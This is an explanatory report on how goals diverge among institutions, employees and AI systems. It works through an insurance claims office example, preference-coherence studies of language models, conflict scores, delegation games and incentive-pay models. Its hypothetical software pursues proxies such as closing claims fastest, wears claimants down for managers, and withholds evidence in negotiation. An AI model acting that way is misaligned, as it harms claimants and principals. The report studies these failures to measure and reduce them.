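# Misaligned utilities between people, institutions and automated agents, and how they can be kept aligned over time

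## What it means for people, institutions and machines to have misaligned goals

Organisations delegate most of their work. A hospital relies on nurses and on software that sorts patients by urgency, and an insurer relies on people and programs to handle its claims. The people have aims of their own, and the software follows an objective that somebody wrote down, perhaps badly. Economists have studied the resulting conflicts between employers and employees, or shareholders and managers, since the 1970s as the principal–agent problem. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) study the related alignment problem of how to make an AI system pursue the goals that people want it to pursue. Both problems arise in socio-technical systems, in which people, organisations and technical systems jointly produce the outcome.

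The parties' goals can differ from the start, or they can diverge later, such as when a company changes its strategy but keeps its old bonus scheme.

### A claims office

The claims office of a public insurer, for example, aims to pay valid claims and refuse invalid ones at a reasonable cost. An employee decides the claims, but software first reads them and sorts them into those to pay at once, those for her to examine and those for the fraud investigators.

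The institution is the principal, the party that delegates a task. The employee and the software are its agents, who carry out the task. These roles depend on the task. The institution is an agent of the legislature that set it up, and the employee becomes a principal when she has the software search for similar cases. If the software also wrote to claimants, requested documents and issued payments with little supervision, it would be what is now called an AI agent.

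A party's utility assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes its choices favour. If the employee regularly clears two easy claims when she could have settled one hard claim correctly, her utility is higher for clearing the two easy ones. The number need not describe a feeling or a conscious goal, so the software can be given a utility too. Two parties are misaligned when they rank the relevant outcomes differently, so that what one chooses is worse for the other.

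Much misalignment arises from proxies, the measurable stand-ins for what a principal wants. The institution cannot tell whether the employee settled a claim correctly without redoing the work, so it counts the cases she closes. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives predictive policing as a real example. Police forces want less crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so developers train the models on past arrests, which largely reflect where officers went. The models therefore send more officers to the same districts, and the new arrests appear to confirm the predictions. Because the models have only arrest data, they cannot distinguish arrests from crime as an experienced officer might.

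Drift is the growth of misalignment over time. Sometimes it happens because a party's goals change. After years of being scored on closed cases, the employee may come to care about the score itself. Misalignment can also grow when goals stay the same but circumstances change. Suppose the software ranks claims higher if it can close them quickly. In ordinary years, most quick claims are also simple and valid, so its ranking matches the institution's in nearly all cases. The two rankings differ on complicated claims, but these are rare until a flood brings in thousands of them. The rankings then differ on most incoming claims.

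### Different goals, different information and plain error

Suppose the office refuses a valid claim for storm damage. The claimant receives the same letter whatever the reason for the refusal. The employee may know that the claim is valid but refuse it because approving it means an hour of paperwork. She may want exactly what the institution wants, but reasonably refuse the claim on the evidence she has because the surveyor's report is in a database she cannot open. Or she may have the report and want the right result, but misread a date.

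Only the employee who is avoiding paperwork ranks the outcomes differently from the institution, so only her refusal is misaligned in the sense used here. The main reason for this distinction is that the remedies differ. Access to the database prevents the refusal caused by missing information, and a second reader catches the misread date. Neither remedy changes the preference of an employee who would rather not do the paperwork, and better information may even help her pick refusals that nobody will question. This also suggests a test, which is to supply the missing fact, correct the slip and see whether the choice changes.

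LaCroix also counts unequal information as a source of misalignment in its own right, drawing on economic theory. In the idealised model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that brings the agent into line even though their goals differ. Conversely, an agent with the same goals as the principal can still do what the principal does not want if the two know different things. Conflicting goals are thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a bad result. That seems right about results, but it is also a reason to distinguish a difference in goals from what economists call agency loss, the value the principal loses because the agent has other goals or better information. An office that loses access to a database has a new problem, but its employee's goals have not changed. Defining misalignment only as a difference in goals does leave out much of what goes wrong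 in practice, including the gaps in information that let an agent with different goals act on them unnoticed.

With machines, errors are harder to distinguish from different goals. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe three steps at which delegation can fail: the principal has to work out what she wants, convey it to the agent, and have the agent turn it into the right actions. They note that some definitions of alignment exclude failures at the last step, such as a system that crashes while attempting the right thing. They also give the example of a developer who wants a hiring filter free of racial bias and removes race from the training data. The filter's choices are still biased because it uses names, addresses and schools that correlate with race. The developer made a mistake, but the result is a filter that consistently favours some candidates over others in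 a way he would reject. This is misalignment if utility is defined by choices.

Researchers can check whether an agent's errors are consistent. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the same task many times and split the error into bias (the model goes wrong in the same way each time) and variance (its answers scatter). They tested models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on exam questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Some of what looks like pursuit of a wrong goal may therefore not be pursuit of any goal. Hägele and colleagues treat bias as the mark of systematic misalignment, which goes a little too far, because consistent errors can have other causes. An employee may misread the same form every day, and a model that lacks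 a fact may give the same wrong answer each time. Repeating the task rules out random error, but researchers also have to change what the agent knows to tell ignorance from a different aim.

### Alignment with an operator and alignment with society

So far the institution's goals have been the standard for alignment. Korinek and Balwit point out that much writing on AI alignment doesn't specify whose goals are meant, and they separate two cases. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society, including everyone the system affects. The difference between the two comes from externalities, which are effects on people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated.

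In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network. He learns that it increases political polarisation but carries on. The system is directly aligned but socially misaligned. In a second version, the developer is dismayed by the polarisation. The same software, with the same effects, now fails on direct alignment too, because the goal he gave it was narrower than what he wanted. Alignment is a relation between a system and a particular party, so inspecting the system alone cannot establish it.

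Direct alignment and social alignment can each occur without the other. Suppose the managers of the claims office want to save money by wearing claimants down, and set the software to answer small valid claims with repeated requests for documents. If the software does this reliably and many claimants give up, it is directly aligned but not socially aligned. Suppose instead that the law requires every insurer to use software that pays any claim meeting published criteria, and the managers cannot switch this off. If they still want to wear claimants down, the software is directly misaligned because it pays anyway, but it is socially aligned, at least on this point. Korinek and Balwit favour rules like this, which bind the AI system itself, partly because some operators will ignore the rules that bind them.

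A society seldom ranks all its options, so Korinek and Balwit's standard of social alignment requires only that a system respect the comparisons on which people broadly agree. Most people would agree that an insurer should not wear claimants down until they abandon valid claims. They would disagree about how much fraud to tolerate for faster payment, so the standard does not settle that question. It also permits some harm. For example, a company whose system wins customers from a rival hurts that rival, but most societies accept competition within the law.

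### Whether there are utilities to align

All of this vocabulary assumes that each party has a ranking that one could compare with another's. There are good reasons to doubt it.

People's choices systematically depart from any stable ranking. They choose differently when the same options are worded differently, and they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reviews this evidence and adds that people cannot weigh some values against each other at all, which leaves gaps in the ranking. It also argues that people often construct their preferences from reasons and values as they go. The employee may have no view on whether compassion or equal treatment matters more until a case forces her to choose.

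An institution has no single mind, and voting may not give it a consistent set of preferences, even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three directors are ranking uses for a surplus. The first ranks them faster payments, fraud checks, lower premiums; the second, fraud checks, lower premiums, faster payments; and the third, lower premiums, faster payments, fraud checks. A majority then prefers faster payments to fraud checks, fraud checks to lower premiums, and lower premiums to faster payments. The board's ranking is circular, so no set of numbers can represent it. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, unless one member dictates the result, no voting rule that meets a few modest conditions can guarantee a complete and consistent group ranking.

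Evidence conflicts on whether AI models have coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), studied language models' choices across many scenarios and concluded that they fit a coherent utility function, and fit it better as models became more capable. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), challenged that claim. They took outcomes from the same study and wrote each in seven versions, from least to most worth choosing. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same alternative. They compared each of 100 such sequences with 30 fixed alternatives. Across 16 model configurations, preference for the outcome rose from the worst version to the best without a dip in an average of only 59.5% of these comparisons. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning enabled, reached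 80.1%, and the full-sized GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. The test is strict, since one small dip fails the whole comparison, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that scale alone makes models coherent.

An agent has a utility only if its ranking of options is complete, meaning it can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for such a ranking by having five models judge which of two moral violations was worse. By a simple majority of choices, 36 of 60 sets fitted a single ranking, but only 8 did when nine in ten choices had to follow it. Reversing the order of the two options changed the result in 26 of 30 cases. Averaging all the results made four of the five models appear to have a consistent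 moral ranking, but that ranking matched none of the individual sets. Wasson and colleagues ran the models without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning made all three sizes of GPT-5.4 more consistent, so models that reason before answering may show less of this inconsistency.

The same problem affects software that estimates what people want. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six language models give numerical judgments of people's preferences over flights, apartments and hotels. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers.

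The usual reply is that a utility is a model of behaviour, whether or not there is a mind behind it. Korinek and Balwit call something an agent whenever it is "useful" to describe it as pursuing goals. A driver who sees someone walk up to a crossing predicts better by assuming the person wants to cross than by calculating the movement of their legs. Similarly, one can infer an institution's ranking from what it funds and rewards without settling whether it has a mind. The results of Ajayi and colleagues lend this reply some support, because they show that a rough utility can predict choices well even where those choices fail a strict test of consistency. They fitted a simple formula to part of the models' choices and used it to predict the rest. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, the formula scored 91.8%, against 66.4% when they shuffled the seven versions.

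A model of behaviour is only as good as the range of conditions under which the behaviour was observed. If the order of two options is enough to reverse a choice, a ranking from one questionnaire may not hold in the next, and an average over many settings may not describe any of them. The same behaviour can also come from different goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a rule favouring simpler explanations cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that a person is working against their own preferences. In a more ordinary case, an employee who approves every borderline claim may sympathise with claimants, dread appeals or believe that the regulations require it. Her record would look the same in all three cases, but if the office abolished appeals, she would lose her reason to approve the claims only if she had been trying to avoid appeals. A list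 of past choices is therefore weak evidence of misaligned goals, and choices made under changed conditions are better evidence.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and propose abandoning preferences as the target of alignment. They want AI systems to meet the standards of a social role instead, as a claims assessor should be fair whatever her manager prefers. Their proposal concerns what to align AI systems with, and it doesn't remove the need to describe what each party's choices actually favour.

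### Alignment over time

Change makes these difficulties worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that it is unclear what alignment with a person means once that person's preferences have changed. LaCroix argues that any fixed solution will eventually fail as a system moves away from the conditions it was designed for, though he presents this as a consequence of his framework and does not test it. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment varied widely or were missing. They proposed to define it as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". Their review is the closest thing to a literature on this report's subject, although it concentrates on computer science and covers less about employers and employees.

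"Dynamic utility alignment" has no established meaning. Here it means that each party's choices keep favouring outcomes compatible with what the others need from that party, even as goals and conditions change.

Whether that is possible in an office like this one depends on what causes drift, when it grows and what limits it. Drift may come from changes in what people want, in what the institution rewards, in the software or in the claims that arrive. A small difference grows under some conditions, but stays small or closes again under others. Pay, supervision, shared norms or regular revision of the objectives may limit it.

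## How misalignment between agents is measured

To tell whether a difference in goals is growing, an organisation must measure it the same way more than once. Researchers have proposed two methods that cover several people and machines at once. One scores how often members of a group hold conflicting goals. The other, the delegation game, compares each agent's utility with its principal's and then measures how well the agents do together.

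### A conflict score for a group

In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024), Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues adapted a model of public controversy to groups of people and AI systems. The agents in the model are any people or machines that hold goals, whether or not they act for somebody else. The model also includes a list of problem areas, on which the agents may want different things. In each area, an agent has at most one goal and a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the area matters to it. Each pair of goals has a conflict value, the probability that the two are incompatible. The value is 0 for identical goals and 1 for goals that exclude each other. An agent with no goal in an area conflicts with nobody there.

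The score for one area is an average over all pairs of agents:

score = average of (conflict between the two goals × √(first agent's weight × second agent's weight))

The square root of the product of the two weights is their geometric mean, which is closer to the lower weight than an ordinary average is. If one agent gives an area a weight of 1 and another gives it 0.04, the result is 0.2. If either agent gives the area a weight of 0, the pair adds nothing to the area's score. When every weight is 1, the area's score is the chance that two agents picked at random have incompatible goals. The overall score is the unweighted average across areas.

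The claims office example now has three employees, two managers and the sorting software. On complicated claims, the employees want each one settled correctly, the managers want a smaller backlog, and the software still favours whatever it can close fastest. Suppose the employees and the software give these claims a weight of 1 and the managers give them 0.64. The calculation below uses invented conflict values.

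| Pair | Number of pairs | Conflict | Mean weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two employees | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two managers | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Employee and manager | 6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.40 |
| Employee and software | 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.40 |
| Manager and software | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The 15 pairs contribute a total of 5.12, so the score for complicated claims is 5.12 ÷ 15, or 0.34. Now suppose that all five people want prompt payment on simple claims, the software's goal conflicts only slightly with theirs (0.1), and every weight is 1. The score for simple claims is then 0.03, and the office's overall score is 0.19.

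That figure depends heavily on which agents the office counts. The software reads every claim, but it is one agent in six and affects the score no more than a part-time employee would. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out hierarchy and power. They still advise against giving some agents more weight than others, because they want the score to help align AI more fairly. Claimants aren't in this population, so the score would fall to 0 if the employees, the managers and the software all came to want claimants to give up.

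### Simulations, and why an even split scores highest

Kierans and colleagues ran five sets of simulations, in which they assigned goals, weights and conflict values to a population and computed the misalignment score. The simulated agents never act or respond to one another. The results therefore show how the formula behaves but are not evidence about real groups.

When the researchers assigned three mutually exclusive goals at random, the misalignment score varied widely in very small groups and settled near two-thirds as the group grew towards 100. Changing the number of problem areas from one to five did not affect this value, because the overall score is an average. Adding goals raised the value, which approaches (k − 1)/k for k mutually exclusive goals, or 0.5 for two goals and 0.8 for five.

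As expected, misalignment depended on the weight given to each goal. In an area with two goals, cutting the weight of one to zero removed all the misalignment. With four goals, about half would remain because the other three would still conflict with each other.

In another set of experiments, Kierans and colleagues gave 120 agents up to ten goals in each area and varied how strongly the goals conflicted. The misalignment score depended only on the average level of conflict. Three areas with conflict values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 scored about the same as a single area at 0.5. An office with one bitter dispute and one area of harmony can therefore score the same as an office with two mild disagreements, even though the bitter dispute is probably more urgent.

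Another test divided 1,000 agents among two to five goals in different proportions. The score was highest when each goal had the same number of supporters, because an even split creates the most pairs of agents who disagree. For example, ten people form 45 pairs. If they are split nine to one between two goals, 9 pairs disagree. A split of seven to three gives 21 such pairs, and five to five gives 25, the most possible with two goals.

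The same reasoning works for any number of goals. Suppose someone leaves a group of seven for a group of three. She used to disagree with the three and now disagrees with the six she left behind, so the number of disagreeing pairs rises by three. Moves from larger to smaller groups keep adding disagreement until the groups are as equal in size as possible.

Finite groups can score above (k − 1)/k, which Kierans and colleagues call an upper bound. By their formula, ten people split evenly between two goals score 25/45, or 0.56, when the bound would be 0.5. The score falls towards 0.5 as an evenly split group grows. The claim that the score peaks at an even split assumes that all the goals conflict equally. If two goals exclude each other and a third is compatible with both, the score is highest when nobody holds the third.

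### A shop and a street

One of the two case studies in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation software. For groceries, the customer wants convenience at a low price, the retailer wants profit, and the software tries to maximise the value of the basket. Kierans and colleagues set the conflict between each pair at 0.1, which gives a misalignment score of 0.09. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, the retailer wants to move stock, and the software still tries to maximise the basket's value. The score here is 0.42, and the overall score is 0.26.

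More than half of the household score comes from the conflict between the customer and the software. Another fifth comes from the conflict between the retailer and its software, whose goal is a proxy for what the retailer wants. This breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows which relationship needs fixing. However, Kierans and colleagues chose the weights and conflict values to illustrate the method, and did not measure any shopper's goals.

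The other case is a street where a self-driving car meets an unexpected pedestrian. The problem areas are eight events that the driving simulator CARLA penalises, such as hitting a pedestrian or running a red light. The car's weights come from the simulator's penalties, and the researchers estimated the pedestrian's. The car and the pedestrian both want to avoid every event, so under the model's rule their conflict should be 0. Kierans and colleagues instead assume that they may disagree about how to avoid these events, and try conflict values of 0.5 and 1.

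In a population of 1,000, the score again peaked when half were cars and half pedestrians, but it was low almost throughout. The weights imply a peak of only about 0.11, even at full conflict. The area concerning hitting a pedestrian would score 0.35 alone. The overall score is lower because it also averages in seven other areas that hardly matter to the pedestrian. For safety, at least, the separate scores matter more than the overall one.

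### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) examines what the agents would do and how much the people they serve would lose as a result, neither of which a conflict score measures. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Each combination of the agents' actions is an outcome, with a utility for each agent and each principal.

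The principals can do badly because an agent doesn't serve its own principal, which is a failure of control, or because the agents work badly together, which is a failure of cooperation. Sourbut and colleagues divide each failure into alignment and capability problems, which gives four measures, all between 0 and 1.

| Measure | What it compares | Value of 1 | Value of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | An agent's preferences and its principal's | Identical | Exactly opposite |
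| Individual capability | What an agent achieves for its own goals and what it could achieve, given the others' actions | The best available | No better than the worst available |
| Collective alignment | The agents' preferences and their combined welfare | All agents have identical preferences | The agents' gains and losses always cancel out |
| Collective capability | The agents' combined welfare and the worst stable outcome | The highest total | No improvement on the worst stable outcome |

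An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no agent can gain by changing only its own action.

Utility has no natural zero or unit. For example, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten leaves its preferences unchanged. Sourbut and colleagues therefore subtract a central value from each utility function and divide the result by its overall size before comparing them. Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the rescaled functions of the agent and its principal. For collective alignment, they measure each agent's distance from the group's combined welfare and give more weight to agents with more at stake.

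In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a coast road. Sourbut and colleagues give the cars and their passengers these utilities:

| First car's route, second car's route | Cars | Passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway, coast | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Coast, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Coast, coast | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it. The passengers get a total of 5 when they could have got 10. Using a simplified measure of the distance between preferences, Sourbut and colleagues find an individual alignment of 1/3 for the first car and 5/6 for the second. The main fault here is in control, because the best outcome would be stable if the cars had their passengers' preferences.

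### Loyal agents and a poor joint result

Perfect control over each agent would not, in general, be enough to align the agents with each other. Suppose two insurers share liability for an accident, and each uses negotiating software that has exactly its insurer's preferences. Each program can share its evidence or withhold it. If both share, the insurers settle cheaply. If only one shares, the other uses the evidence against it. If both withhold, the insurers go to court.

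| | Second shares | Second withholds |
|---|---|---|
| First shares | 9, 9 | 0, 10 |
| First withholds | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

Withholding yields 10 instead of 9 if the other program shares, and 1 instead of 0 if it withholds. Two loyal and competent programs therefore both withhold, and the insurers save a total of 2 when sharing would have saved them 18. Individual alignment and individual capability are both 1. Collective capability is 0, and collective alignment is about 0.22 by the distance that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments.

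This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The difference between an insurer's best and worst results is 10, and the average insurer loses 8 of that, or 80%. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss in games of this form can come arbitrarily close to 100%. An insurer that audited its own software would find nothing wrong with it.

Giving the agents similar goals may not help either. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two travellers who lost identical luggage each name its value. The airline pays both the lower figure, plus a small bonus for whoever named it and minus a small penalty for the other. Each does best by slightly undercutting the other, so the only stable outcome is for both to name the minimum. Sourbut and colleagues show that as the number of possible figures grows, collective alignment and the share of value lost both approach 1. In such cases the agents need collective capability, which is anything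 that lets them avoid this outcome, including communication, binding commitments, norms and institutions.

The paper's main theorem gives an upper bound on the principals' losses. The bound increases with each agent's misalignment with its principal, the agents' individual mistakes and their failure to cooperate. It includes a further term when the agents' total utility gives the parties different relative weights from the principals' total utility. Small mistakes can cause disproportionately large losses. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game in which the best outcome for everyone is stable, but slightly imperfect agents can end up close to the worst outcome.

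They also tested the measures on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes, changing one measure at a time and holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose as each of the four measures increased. Alignment mattered more than capability, and they attribute this to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the theoretical limits became less informative. As with the conflict score, the tests involved no real people or deployed AI systems.

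### What each method needs to know

The conflict score needs a goal and a weight from every member in every area. For an office of 50 people and five areas, that is 250 goals and 250 weights, which a staff survey could collect. The conflict values are harder to collect, because somebody has to judge how far "settle it correctly" excludes "reduce the backlog", and two judges may disagree. Kierans and colleagues also leave open how to learn an agent's goals. Asking a software agent about its goals is unreliable, because changing the order of the options easily reverses language models' choices.

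Fully specifying a delegation game requires a utility for every principal and every agent in every outcome. Ten agents with two actions each can produce 1,024 outcomes, so ten principals and ten agents require more than 20,000 numbers. Sourbut and colleagues estimated alignment quite well from a limited sample of outcomes, but their samples included the utilities themselves, which a real observer would have to infer from choices.

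Capability is much harder to estimate, because doing so requires knowing what the agents could have achieved but did not. Sourbut and colleagues' method requires observing the agents both alone and together, and even then it gives only upper limits.

The delegation game also assumes one agent for each principal, which excludes many AI systems. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes a principal that splits a task among several sub-agents and combines their answers, for instance by a vote. The conflict score can include any number of sub-agents, but it doesn't represent who delegated what to whom.

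### Whether utilities can be compared across parties

Individual alignment can be measured without a common unit, because rescaling removes the units. But utilities can only be added if they share a unit, so the passengers' total of 10 is meaningful only if a point is worth the same to both passengers.

Suppose the cars did have their passengers' preferences. The first passenger's utilities range from 2 to 4 and the second's from 0 to 6, while both cars' utilities range from 0 to 6. Cars that maximised their own total would treat the passengers' stakes as equal, although the second passenger has three times as much at stake. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and capable agents reach an outcome in which no principal can gain without another losing. But this outcome is certain to give the principals their highest total utility only if the agents' utilities have the same relative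 sizes as the principals'. In a negotiation between a claimant's agent and an insurer's, giving both sides equal weight could save the insurer a little money while the claimant loses the money for rent.

*The Axiom of Consent* (2026) makes a similar objection to measures based on correlation between objectives. Two parties' objectives can correlate perfectly even when one party has far more at stake, and an aggregate can hide a minority who oppose a choice and could lose heavily from it.

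Comparing utilities is even more doubtful for machines, since their utility numbers may not measure any wellbeing. Sourbut and colleagues suggest using whether every party gains as the standard instead. This requires no common unit, but it gives no way to choose between a settlement that is better for the employee and one that is better for the manager.

The conflict score does not use utilities, but it still has the problem of comparing agents. It multiplies one agent's weight by another's, which assumes that a weight of 0.5 means the same to both. In the street example, one weight is a simulator's penalty and the other is a guess about a pedestrian. In a staff survey, a department that marked every area as very important would raise the score even if there were no more conflict.

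### Measuring change

Both methods measure misalignment at a single moment. Kierans and colleagues suggest repeating their measurement to produce a series of scores over time. Sourbut and colleagues study games that agents play once, and mention Markov games, in which the situation changes from one round to the next, as future work. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) argues for treating alignment among AI agents as a dynamic and social process. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) observes that an artificial agent is not fixed at the moment of delegation, so a measurement taken then may soon be out of date.

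Repeated scores would show whether a gap is stable, widening or closing, and whether it changed after an event such as a new bonus scheme. They would not show why it changed, which is a question for the models of drift discussed later, and the scores may change even if nobody has changed their mind.

If one of the three employees in the claims office adopts the managers' goal and gives it the same weight they do, the score for complicated claims falls from 0.34 to 0.30. It also falls to 0.30 if she resigns and the office replaces her with someone who already thinks like the managers. If nobody leaves and the office hires three more people who agree with the existing employees, the score falls to 0.28. Every employee still disagrees with the software as much as before, but the score falls because a larger share of the pairs now consists of employees who agree with each other.

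The office can separate these cases if it records goals by person. It should calculate the score on both dates using only the members present both times. In the resignation example, that score is 0.35 on both dates, so the whole change comes from turnover. The list of problem areas must also stay the same, because adding a third area on which everybody agrees would cut the office's overall score from 0.19 to 0.12.

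Even with fixed membership, a lower score may not mean better alignment. If the employees stop caring about complicated claims and their weight drops from 1 to 0.25, the score falls from 0.34 to 0.18, though the goals conflict as much as before. And if a whole team gradually abandons one goal for an incompatible one, its score rises from 0 and then returns to 0, so someone who looked only at the first and last scores would miss the change. The office therefore needs to record the goals themselves, along with an outside standard such as its legal duties.

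Individual alignment usefully compares an agent with a particular principal, but it too can change when nobody's preferences have, because it depends on how much weight each outcome gets. Sourbut and colleagues give every outcome some weight, even if it never occurs. Outcomes could instead be weighted by how often they occur. If the distance used in their experiments is weighted this way, individual alignment is 1 − ½√(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two utilities. Unrelated preferences then score about 0.29.

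Suppose the institution and its software each treat half of the simple claims and half of the complicated ones as urgent. They agree on every simple claim and disagree on every complicated one. Individual alignment is 0.86 in a year when 2% of claims are complicated, but 0.23 in a flood year like the one described earlier, when 60% are. An organisation should hold the mix of claims constant between measurements to detect changed preferences, but use the claims that are actually arriving to measure its current exposure.

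## Economic models in which goals differ but stay fixed

An institution that finds a gap between its goals and an employee's must decide how much of it to close. Most economic models of this decision assume that both sides' goals stay fixed and that the institution can adjust only pay, job descriptions or hiring. In several of these models, the best arrangement leaves the institution and the employee partly misaligned.

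### Paying for results when effort is hidden

In the standard model, the claims office cannot see how hard its employee works. It sees only her output, which also depends on luck, such as how many claimants send complete documents. The office therefore pays her a fixed sum plus a share b of her output:

pay = fixed sum + b × output, where output = effort + noise

She dislikes effort, and each further unit is harder for her than the last. The model sets the total cost of effort e at ½ce², where c measures how steeply the cost rises. She is also risk-averse, so she would accept a lower average income if it were steadier. If r measures her risk aversion and s² is the variance of the noise, the risk from a share b is as bad for her as losing ½rb²s² of income.

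An extra unit of effort earns her b and costs her ce, so she works until the two are equal, at e = b/c. The ideal effort is 1/c, because it takes account of the whole output and not only her share. The office then chooses b. The fixed sum has to leave her at least as well off as her next-best job would, or she will quit, so the office ends up paying for both her effort and her risk. Apart from whatever she could earn elsewhere, it keeps

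net gain = b/c − b²/(2c) − ½rb²s²

This is largest when 1/c − b/c − rbs² = 0, which gives

b = 1/(1 + rcs²)

When r, c and s² are all 1, the best share is 0.5 and the employee supplies half the ideal effort.

| Share b | Effort (average output) | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
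| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

She would choose the effort the office wants only if she received the full share. But she would then bear all the risk, and compensating her for it would use up the whole gain. Raising the share from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 0.25 to output and 0.31 to costs, so the office does better to tolerate the remaining misalignment. If it could see her effort, it could pay for the ideal amount and gain 0.5, so the agency loss is 0.25.

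The best share falls as noise increases. With a variance of 4, it is 0.2. The office can raise the share by reducing the noise, for example by not holding incomplete files against her. With no noise or no risk aversion, the best share is 1 and the trade-off disappears.

Hidden effort can be expensive even without risk aversion, if the principal cannot fine the agent for poor results. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* gives the example of a gold miner whose hard work raises the chance of finding $2,000 worth of gold, rather than $500, from one in three to two in three. On a flat wage he shirks, and the employer expects $1,000. A $100 bonus for a large find persuades him to work, and the employer's expected profit rises to about $1,433. The bonus is enough to persuade any miner whose effort costs him no more than $33, but a miner who works hard expects to collect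 $67. The difference is called an agency rent, income beyond what the agent needs to accept the job.

### When pay covers only part of the job

Most jobs combine several tasks, and some are easier to measure than others. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. Suppose the employee divides an 8-hour day between speed, which means getting through the queue, and care, which means checking that each decision is right. The institution gains

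4 × √(hours on speed) + 4 × √(hours on care)

Because of the square roots, the first hour on either task is worth more than the eighth. The best division is 4 hours each, for a value of 16.

Left to herself, the employee would weight speed and care equally, as the institution does. The office then introduces a bonus for closed cases, which raises her weight on speed to 3 and leaves care at 1. She shifts time to speed until an extra hour is worth the same to her on either task. At that point she spends nine times as many hours on speed as on care, 7.2 hours compared with 0.8. The value to the institution falls to 14.3. The bonus would still appear to have worked, because the office measures the value from speed, which rises from 8 to 10.7, while nobody measures the value from care, which falls from 8 to 3.6.

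The office cannot pay for care because it cannot measure it, but it can weaken the bonus for speed. If a weaker bonus reduces her weight on speed to 2, she spends 6.4 hours on speed and 1.6 on care, and the value is 15.2. With no bonus, the value returns to 16.

The bonus can only do harm in this example, because her hours are fixed. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the agent also chooses how much to work, so a bonus may bring enough extra effort to make up for the distortion. At the 7.2-to-0.8 split, the employee would have to work 10 hours to produce a value of 16. A strong bonus that lengthened her day from 8 hours to 9 would still leave the institution worse off. But if she would work only 6 evenly divided hours without the bonus, the value would be 13.9, and a bonus that got her to work 8 hours would be worth paying despite the distortion.

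The argument for weak incentives also assumes that the tasks compete. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes tasks as substitutes when effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and as complements when it makes it easier. If reading a file carefully also made the decision quicker, a bonus for speed would encourage care. The argument further assumes that the employee will take some care without being paid for it. If she took none, removing the bonus would reduce speed without increasing care.

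### Hiring a misaligned manager on purpose

Holmström later suggested splitting the job, so that one employee handles simple claims for a bonus and another handles complicated claims on a salary. But somebody still has to decide how much money and staff each side gets, and that decision cannot be split. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) studies the manager who makes that decision.

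Their manager divides a firm's resources between two goals, such as profit and environmental performance. She knows more than the board about what each use of the money will achieve. The board measures both goals imperfectly, but it measures profit much better than environmental performance. It pays her a fixed sum plus a share of measured performance on each goal. Chaigneau and Sahuguet restrict pay to this simple form partly because managers can game the alternatives. A manager who earns a bonus only above some threshold, for instance, may take reckless risks to reach it.

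Strong incentives encourage the manager to use what she knows. When a goal is poorly measured, they also encourage her to spend money on whatever improves the measure, even if it doesn't serve the goal. The board therefore pays more for profit than for environmental performance, which is harder to measure, but this makes her put too much into profit. Raising the environmental bonus would encourage her to game the measure again. The solution is to hire a manager who cares more about the environment than the board does.

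The model gives the size of the ideal bias. When true and measured results are equally variable for both goals, it is

manager's preferred share for profit = firm's preferred share − (ρ₁ − ρ₂)/(3m + f)

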